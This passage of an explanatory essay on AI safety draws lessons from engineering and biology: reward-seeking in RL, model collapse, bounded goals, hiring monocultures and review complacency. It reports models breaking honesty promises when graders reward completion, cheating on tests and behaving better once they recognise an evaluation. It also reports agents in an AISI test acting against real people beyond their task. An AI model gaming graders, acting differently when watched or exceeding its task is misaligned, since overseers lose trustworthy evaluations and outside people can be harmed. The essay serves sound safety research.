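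The two parties have to disagree because a model may infer one party's wishes from another's. In early trials, a model that Højmark and colleagues had trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned from documents describing a single party that European law favoured a certain style, and concluded that the leadership must want it too. When the parties' preferences were opposed, the method correctly identified whom each of three such models had learned to please, in tests on short programming tasks.

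They then examined saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that had no safety training. In one test, the model has promised to be honest with a supervisor but can finish its task only by breaking the promise:

| Promises broken | Early in training | Late in training |
|---|---|---|
| Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task | 40% | 87% |
| Documents say the grader rewards honesty | 24% | 9% |
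| Gap in log-odds | 0.7 | 4.2 |

The last row uses the measure that Højmark and colleagues prefer. For rates r₁ and r₂ it is

gap = ln(r₁/(1 − r₁)) − ln(r₂/(1 − r₂))

which still registers changes when a rate is close to 0 or 100 per cent and has little room to move.

The late version broke its promise about as often before seeing any documents as after learning from them that graders reward finishing the task. The large gap therefore comes mainly from the other belief, which made the model honest. This is not very reassuring, because it suggests that the model's honesty depended on its belief about what the grader rewarded.

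Across 14 programming tests, the model also sided more with graders as training went on, while its choices between other parties changed little. The trend was stronger on some tests than on others. In a separate comparison, a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that had learned to cheat on tests responded more to graders' preferences than the original did, with an average shift of 86 percentage points compared with 33.

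These results cover programming tasks and an unreleased line of o3 models, and later safety training might have changed the pattern. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find that reward-seeking grew. One student replication on a different model doesn't overturn the o3 result, but it leaves open which features of a training run matter.

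### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

Reinforcement learning works somewhat like natural selection. Its effect on a behaviour depends on how common the behaviour is at the start and how much better it scores than the alternatives. The *Beam Model Technical Report* uses an equation from population genetics that combines these two factors, and compares its predictions with 318 training runs. The equation predicted the spread of behaviours more accurately than starting frequency alone did.

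Suppose training doubles the odds of a behaviour every ten updates. A behaviour that starts in 1 per cent of answers will appear in about 91 per cent after 100 updates, while one that starts in 0.01 per cent will appear in only about 9 per cent. A developer who stopped there might think the second behaviour unimportant, but another 100 updates would take it to 99 per cent.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) develops this approach into a framework called trait selection decomposition. The framework expresses the training pressures on a trait as measurable quantities, and its predictions held up in tests on several models and training methods. One prediction is that, for the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as reward-seeking.

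Suppose a habit's odds double with every 100 updates that favour it, and a training run has 1,000 updates. If the run uses a single environment, all 1,000 updates can favour a trick that works only there, which multiplies its odds by about 1,000. If the run covers 100 environments, only ten updates favour each local trick, and its odds grow by 7 per cent. But working out what the grader checks is useful in all 100 environments, so all 1,000 updates can still favour that strategy. This assumes that what the model learns in one environment carries over to the others.

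*Physics of RL*, an earlier analysis of a toy model, reaches a similar conclusion. The rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more variety it takes for it to win, but in the toy model enough variety could always make up for that rarity.

More varied training is a standard remedy for narrow shortcuts because it includes cases where the shortcut fails. It may not remove the shortcut of anticipating the grader, because every environment has a grader, and a model that anticipates it correctly doesn't fail in any of them. In engineering terms, the grader is a common cause that all the environments share.

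Varied training environments should favor doing the task properly as well as reward-seeking, because both strategies work in many environments. Which one becomes dominant depends on how common each is at the start and how often the grader rewards something the developer didn't intend, since reward-seeking scores higher in those cases. Graders that make fewer mistakes would therefore weaken the pressure toward reward-seeking, even in very varied training.

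Some evidence suggests that broad training can work well. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI used reinforcement learning to reward traits like honesty in realistic situations from fields such as health and education. Behaviour improved on dozens of tests, including tests outside those fields, and the gains persisted when people tried to undo them. This shows that good behaviour can spread as widely as bad behaviour. The results don't fully explain why the model behaved well, since a reward-seeking model that recognised an alignment test would also try to score highly on it.

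### When models train on model output

Another training loop forms when people publish text written by models and developers collect it to train new models. If each model learned only from the previous model's output, errors would build up over successive generations.

Rare material disappears first. Suppose one document in 1,000 mentions a certain medieval poet, and a model that has learned this rate exactly writes 1,000 documents to train its successor. The probability that none of them mentions the poet is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent, and in that case no later model can learn about the poet. The poet can also be lost by chance in a later round, and the overall probability of loss within ten rounds is about 84 per cent.

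Ilia Shumailov and colleagues named the problem "model collapse" and made it widely known with *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (*Nature*, 2024). They trained the small language model OPT-125M on Wikipedia articles, had it generate a replacement for that text, trained the next model on the replacement, and repeated the process. The models got worse, and by the ninth generation a prompt about medieval architecture led to a list of jackrabbits with tails of various colours. The damage was minor when they kept a tenth of the original text in each generation's training data.

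Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied the same year, in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, that developers don't usually throw away old data. They compared replacing the data at each generation with adding to it. For a simple statistical model that fits a line to noisy data, they worked out the error after n generations, taking the error of a model trained on real data as 1:

error if new data replaces the old = n

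error if new data joins the old = 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²

In linear regression, if each generation trains only on the previous model's output, the squared error due to noise after ten generations is 10 times what it was after the first. If each generation's output is added to the earlier data instead, the error is about 1.55 times as large after ten generations and never exceeds about 1.64 times. This is because the newest data is only 1/n of the total by the nth generation, so its noise moves the result by 1/n as much and adds 1/n² as much to the squared error. Experiments with language models and image generators showed the same contrast.

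Keeping real data prevents a runaway decline, but synthetic data may still do some harm. Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues argued in *Strong Model Collapse* (2025) that even 1 per cent of synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. Averaging shows how this could happen. If 1 per cent of measurements are 10 units too high, the average will stay 0.1 units too high however many people collect. Dohmatob and colleagues described a limit on improvement, whereas Shumailov and colleagues described a decline. In *Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025), Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues complained that researchers were using the term in eight senses, and argued that the most alarming predictions assume conditions unlike those in real practice.

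Filtering model output before training on it matters, as does mixing it with other data. Reinforcement learning also trains a model on model output, and it can improve the model because the grader, such as a proof checker, adds information the model lacked. The risk of making a model worse is greatest when the training loop receives no outside information.

*Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas* (Zhong, October 2026) came close to that extreme by letting a model with two billion parameters set its own reward. After each answer, the model chose a number from 0 to 9, and training made highly rated answers more likely. Zhong ran this 60 times from the same starting model, with the same prompts in the same order, and the resulting models differed widely. Some professed human-like feelings, one called itself the Guardian Angel of China, and one praised its own answer as a "full Band 10/10".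 Zhong calls it mostly a toy project, but it illustrates how small chance differences early in training can grow when no outside reference pulls the models back.

By 2026, collapse looked unlikely for developers who keep human data and check what they add to it. It is less clear how much unlabelled model output they can train on before it limits improvement, particularly on subjects that few people write about and no program can check.

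### Would a bounded goal help?

If training makes a model worse by pushing a score ever higher, one remedy is to give the score a set point. The economist Herbert Simon used "satisficing" to mean choosing something good enough instead of searching for the best. A homeostatic goal is similar but also has an upper limit, just as body temperature has to stay within a range.

In the agreeableness example, stopping when the score reached 20 would give a true value of 8, compared with −72 at the score's peak. Stopping at 10 would give about 7.6, so the target doesn't need to be exact. But stopping at 27 would give 0, and a developer who sees only the scores can't tell that 20 is a better target than 27.

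*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) provides evidence that meeting a threshold can be enough for some qualities. In a test of one reward model, whose harmlessness scores ran from −36 to 0, GPT-4 judged more than 90 per cent of the answers scoring at least −12 to be harmless. The paper's method therefore requires harmlessness only to reach a threshold, and maximises helpfulness. When GPT-4 compared answers for helpfulness, the method's answers won or tied more often than those of an earlier method that traded the two scores off, by a margin of 22.3 per cent.

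This only partly tests the idea. The method steers each token choice while the model runs and doesn't change what the model has learned. It still maximises one score without limit, so Goodhart's law applies to helpfulness. Up to a tenth of the answers above the threshold may also be harmful.

A bounded goal also doesn't determine how a system reaches it. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) describes agents that received a bounded reward for keeping artificial needs satisfied. The agents learned to repeat a low-effort action that reset those needs and stopped solving their task, although solving it would have earned more reward. The researchers then used a computer search to look for a better set of drives. When they retrained agents on the drives it found and added an effortless reset, learning collapsed again, and the agents did worse than ones rewarded only for the task. An agent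 that just keeps resetting its needs is useless but not very dangerous, so this result counts against bounded goals as a way to get work done more than as a way to limit harm.

More worryingly, a capable agent could pursue a modest goal without restraint. Suppose an agent has to keep between 90 and 110 boxes in a warehouse, and chooses whatever makes success most likely. With 100 boxes, it may be 99 per cent sure of success. It could raise that to 99.9 per cent by recounting them, and a little further by locking everyone else out. Even when the number of boxes is at its set point, the agent has a reason to do more, because the probability of success can always go a little higher.

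Limiting the search avoids this. Developers already do so loosely by penalising a model for moving too far from its starting version. Jessica Taylor proposed a stricter method in *Quantilizers* (2016). The system ranks by score the actions that a trusted source, such as a person, might take, and picks at random from the best tenth of them by probability. This makes any action at most ten times as likely as it was for the source. If a person would do something catastrophic once in a million decisions, the system would do it at most once in 100,000. This guarantee holds even if the score is badly wrong, but it requires a safe source, and the risk adds up for an agent that makes thousands of decisions a day.

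## Which lessons from engineering and biology fail to transfer to AI?

Redundancy, diversity and feedback stabilize a system only under certain conditions, just as a quantilizer is only as safe as the source it imitates. Engineers can usually count on parts that wear out at different times, instruments that don't alter what they measure, and tested operating limits. Living populations keep producing new variants. AI systems often lack these conditions, although their developers sometimes have a substitute that aircraft designers don't.

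### Copies that never wear out

Two engines on an airliner rarely wear out on the same flight, because they differ in age, use and repair history. For planes that fly long routes over water, airlines also avoid having one mechanic do the same job on both engines during a single maintenance visit, since a repeated mistake could stop both.

Servers break down separately, so spare servers help keep a model running, as an engineer would expect. But extra copies of the model don't protect against its errors, because every copy has the same weights. If criminals invent a kind of payment that a bank's fraud-detection model misses, all the copies will miss it.

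Identical copies of an AI model are easier to repair than identical aircraft. OpenAI restored the earlier version of GPT-4o in about a day, whereas an airline would have to send a mechanic to every plane. Central repair can begin only after someone has found the fault, but a failure in one copy reveals the fault in all the others. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) similarly suggest that hiring discrimination might be easier to detect if one algorithm determines every outcome than if many algorithms interact.

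### One model, many employers

Copies of a model can link otherwise unconnected organisations. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) use "algorithmic monoculture" to describe many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm. The term comes from farming, where a single disease can destroy a region's harvest if every field has the same crop.

Suppose ten employers screen applicants with ten different models, and each model wrongly rejects 10 per cent of qualified people. If the errors are independent, a qualified person who applies to all ten has a one in ten billion chance of being rejected by every employer. If the employers all use one model with the same error rate, the chance is one in ten. No employer would notice the difference, because each still rejects 10 per cent of qualified applicants.

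Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, looked for this effect in records from pymetrics, a company that scored job applicants on online games. The records covered 3.4 million applicants and 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. The 1,746 positions shared 555 models. The models drew on many of the same games, and pymetrics reused a person's results for 330 days.

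Of the people who applied for four positions, 10 per cent failed the screening for all four. The average position turned down 42 per cent of applicants, so if the decisions had been independent, about 3 per cent would have failed all four. This comparison is rough because some positions were harder to get than others, but the researchers allowed for this in their own calculation and still found more people rejected from every position than chance would produce. Among people who applied for ten positions, 4 per cent failed the screening for all ten.

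Some of these people may have been unsuitable for all the jobs, and the study didn't test whether the games predict good work. Bommasani and colleagues compared their results with an experiment in which 108 large American companies received 83,000 invented applications. In that experiment, complete rejections were about as common as expected by chance, but the applications were equally appealing by design, so the companies had little reason to agree on whom to reject.

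The monoculture was also only partial. When the researchers ran 939 applicants through 495 of the models, every applicant passed at least 52. An applicant would have had to apply for 25 positions to bring the risk of being rejected by all of them below one in 1,000, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent.

Hedden and Raghavan reply that if the number of jobs is fixed, a shared algorithm leaves no more people unemployed than separate ones would. An employer with a vacancy hires the best applicant still available, so a person who loses one job to a stronger candidate may get the next. My ten-employer example would then be misleading, because it treats passing the screening as getting a job.

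Kleinberg and Raghavan identify a different cost, which is that sharing a better algorithm can lower the quality of the people hired. Suppose two firms each hire one of three applicants, only one of whom is good. They choose in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked person still available. Each firm's own method puts the good applicant first half the time, and otherwise ranks all three at random. A shared model puts the good applicant first 70 per cent of the time, and otherwise also ranks at random. A firm's chance of hiring the good applicant is then:

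| | Rival uses its own method | Rival uses the shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own method | 45.8% | 40.8% |
| Firm uses the shared model | 54.2% | 45.0% |

Each firm is more likely to hire the good applicant if it uses the shared model, whatever its rival does. But if both firms use it, each has a 45.0 per cent chance of hiring that applicant, compared with 45.8 per cent if neither does. The good applicant also goes unhired 10 per cent of the time instead of 8.3 per cent, because neither firm has a second opinion when the shared model ranks that applicant last.

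The loss in this example is small, and it may usually be small in practice. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts a limit on the loss in one model of a hiring market, and concludes that monoculture in that model doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare. Hedden and Raghavan add that a shared algorithm could combine many separate ones. In their simulations, firms made the best hires when they all used the average of their separate estimates, slightly worse hires when each used its own, and the worst hires when they all used a single firm's estimate. Hedden and Raghavan doubt that combining algorithms is practical, since somebody would still have to build and maintain all the separate ones.

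### What keeps a population diverse

A population can survive a new disease if some of its members happen to resist it, because their offspring replace any that die. Selection alone would gradually use up this variety, but mutation keeps adding more, and rare types can have an advantage when a parasite has adapted to the most common type. Pezzulo and Levin (2026), in *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence*, add that organisms must keep adapting to stronger rivals and to changes in their own parts.

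Competition among AI developers is also a form of selection, but it tends to concentrate use on a few models. Customers move to the leading model, other companies build products on it, and rival developers copy successful methods and train on similar data. Counting suppliers can therefore overstate the diversity of the models in use. Ghanem notes that a checker can be technically, managerially and financially independent of a developer, as a software verification standard requires, and still license the same model.

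Kim and colleagues, who found that accurate models tend to share errors even when different companies make them, simulated the effect on hiring. Up to 20 firms ranked the same applicants for the same job, and each interviewed the top quarter. If every firm used the same model, 75 per cent of applicants would get no interview, compared with 0.3 per cent if 20 firms ranked them independently at random. When each firm picked a language model at random, the figure was about 20 per cent. Mixing models therefore helped a great deal, but much less than independence would have. Some of the agreement between models presumably reflected real differences between applicants. Better models may not solve the problem either, since *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023) found that improving individual models mostly did not stop the same people from getting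 bad results from all of them.

A market could still provide an equivalent of natural selection. If one model fails, customers can switch to another in days, far faster than a population can recover from a disease. But customers must be able to switch, and the alternative must have different weaknesses and already have enough users to show that it works.

Developers would also need a reward for being different. In the two-firm example, when a firm's rival uses the shared model, which is right 70 per cent of the time, a private method needs to be right only about 61 per cent of the time to be the firm's better choice, because it can find good applicants the shared model misses. Hedden and Raghavan expect such incentives to limit the harm from monoculture, but they exist only where organisations compete for the same thing. A hospital gains nothing from using a scan-reading model that makes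 different mistakes from the one in the next town's hospital, so someone else would have to pay for the variety.

Hedden and Raghavan give more weight to another objection to monoculture, that a shared system may stop exploring. If the first few recruiters skip someone's profile, a hiring platform may stop showing it and then never collect the evidence that would correct its mistake. If there were several separate platforms, the profile would disappear from all of them only if each made that mistake separately.

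### Tests that a model can recognise

A language model may recognise a test and behave differently, whereas a room stays at the same temperature when someone hangs a thermometer on the wall. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 voiced suspicion that it was being tested in about 13 per cent of the transcripts from one automated assessment. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reported that by June 2026 Chinese models had gone within months from almost never recognising tests to nearly matching American ones. In December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), written for the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), reported that many of the properties that help people catch misbehaving agents are weakening.

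Tests act as the sensor in a feedback loop when developers use them to correct a model's behaviour. A constant error in that sensor is manageable, because a developer who knew that tests showed half the real rate of cheating could double the figure. But recognising a test seems to affect models differently. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a task, saying it was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34 to 7 per cent, while its predecessor's fell only from 57 to 53 per cent. A developer who accepted any rate below 10 per cent would have approved Fable 5.2 only if the test included that line. This was a quick experiment on one artificial task, and peralice calls the results tentative.

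Tests can also make a model look less safe than it is in real use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' behaviour in safety tests and in similar situations during real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured changed its score substantially, with correct and incorrect descriptions having opposite effects. A low score may therefore mean that the model misunderstood what the test was for.

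Developers can't correct for an effect without knowing its direction. Anthropic's audits of Claude Mythos 5.2 linked the model's awareness of being tested to a specific choice it made in 43 per cent of transcripts. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that the company said little about whether those choices made the model look better or worse.

Engineers have dealt before with products that behave differently when tested. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to recognise laboratory tests and reduce their emissions during them, and researchers exposed the difference by measuring the exhaust on the road. OpenAI has similarly begun to track the gap between how its models behave in tests and in real use. In 2025 Anthropic called for more realistic tests, and it also encourages its models to behave the same way whether or not a situation looks like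 a test. Measuring behaviour in real use is the most direct of these remedies, but it can reveal a dangerous behaviour only after the model has had a chance to do harm.

### Reviewers who stop checking

Frank's paradox, in which a new protection allows older ones to decay, can apply to people too. A reviewer who almost never finds a mistake has little reason to keep looking hard. In 1993 Raja Parasuraman and colleagues had volunteers carry out simulated flying tasks while an automatic system monitored the engines. The volunteers missed far more of the system's failures when it had been consistently reliable than when its reliability had varied.

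AI-written work can create the same false confidence. Ghanem cites a controlled study in which people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than people without one, but were more likely to believe their code was secure. The study used an early assistant, and current models may write safer code. The misplaced confidence matters more for review, because people who feel sure of their work are less likely to check it.

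The political scientist Scott Sagan argued in 2004 that adding guards at nuclear sites could make the sites less secure. Each guard may leave a problem to the others, and managers who feel well protected may take more risks. Every extra guard also raises the chance that one of them will help an attacker.

Suppose one attentive reviewer misses 10 per cent of errors. Two such reviewers who err independently would both miss only 1 per cent. But if each relaxes because the other is there, and misses 30 per cent, they will both miss 9 per cent, hardly better than one attentive reviewer. If each misses more than about 32 per cent, the pair will miss more errors than one attentive reviewer would alone.

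Automatic monitors don't get bored, but the people around them can still become careless, for example by running riskier experiments because a monitor is in place. This decay is easier to reverse than the biological kind. Airport security systems insert images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage, which helps keep staff alert and shows how many they miss. Companies could plant known errors in AI-written work for the same purposes.

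They could also ask people to review less. Ghanem would decide how much autonomy to give a system partly by how serious its actions are, whether they can be undone and how easy the results are to verify. In a 2025 contest run by DARPA, an American defence research agency, AI systems working without human help found 54 of 63 planted software flaws, along with 18 real ones that were previously unknown. Human reviewers might add little to a task like that, and could instead review actions that are harder to check.

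### Operating limits and irreversible actions

Before an airliner carries passengers, engineers establish the range of speeds, altitudes and loads within which it can fly safely, and test it near the edges of that range. This works because the aircraft's behaviour depends on a fairly small number of quantities and usually changes smoothly with them. If it handles well at two nearby speeds, engineers can be fairly confident about the speeds in between.

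A language model's inputs have no such limits. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible 20-token prompts, and similar prompts don't always get similar answers. Ghanem cites tests in which GPT-4 judged whether pieces of code were vulnerable. Trivial renaming reversed its answer in about one case in six, and adding unrelated functions did so in about one in four. GPT-4 dates from 2023 and newer models may be steadier, but a developer still can't assume that a model will handle a new prompt well just because it handled a similar one well.

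Testing more prompts gives only limited assurance that an AI system is reliable. If a system passes n independent tests without a failure, a standard statistical rule implies, with 95 per cent confidence, that its failure rate is at most about 3/n. Showing that it fails less than once in a billion uses would therefore take about three billion tests, all representative of real use. This is why Bloomfield and Rushby prefer simple guards to testing alone.

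Developers can bring an AI system closer to an aircraft's situation by narrowing what it does. Engineers call the conditions in which a system is meant to work its operational design domain. A driverless taxi, for example, might run only on certain streets and in good weather. A model that only sorts invoices could have a similarly limited domain, but a general assistant could not, because users expect it to handle whatever they ask.

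Living things can cope with conditions that played no part in their evolutionary history. Pezzulo and Levin describe flatworms whose heads disintegrated when researchers exposed them to barium, which was new to the species, and which then grew new heads that could tolerate it. A model with fixed weights can't rebuild itself like this, but its developers can retrain it after a failure. Retraining works only if the failure is survivable, as losing a head is for a flatworm. Bloomfield and Rushby similarly accept learning from failures for some new technologies, but say that it isn't directly applicable where the harm would be irreversible.

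Some of the harm that AI agents do is already hard to undo. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes a cybersecurity test in which agents took sustained action against real people, well beyond their assigned task. The institute had given them internet access to match the tools of a real attacker. It then paused its riskiest tests, tightened controls on internet access and added real-time monitoring. Those changes should protect people during later tests, but they came too late for those the agents had already targeted.

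Developers can gain time by delaying an agent's actions or making them reversible. A bank could hold an agent's payments before sending them, and a company could keep backups of the files its agents delete. The delay must be longer than the time it takes to detect and stop a mistake. OpenAI's targets allow up to an hour between detecting misbehaviour and pausing a job, so a one-hour hold on a payment could be too short even if the monitor noticed the problem immediately.
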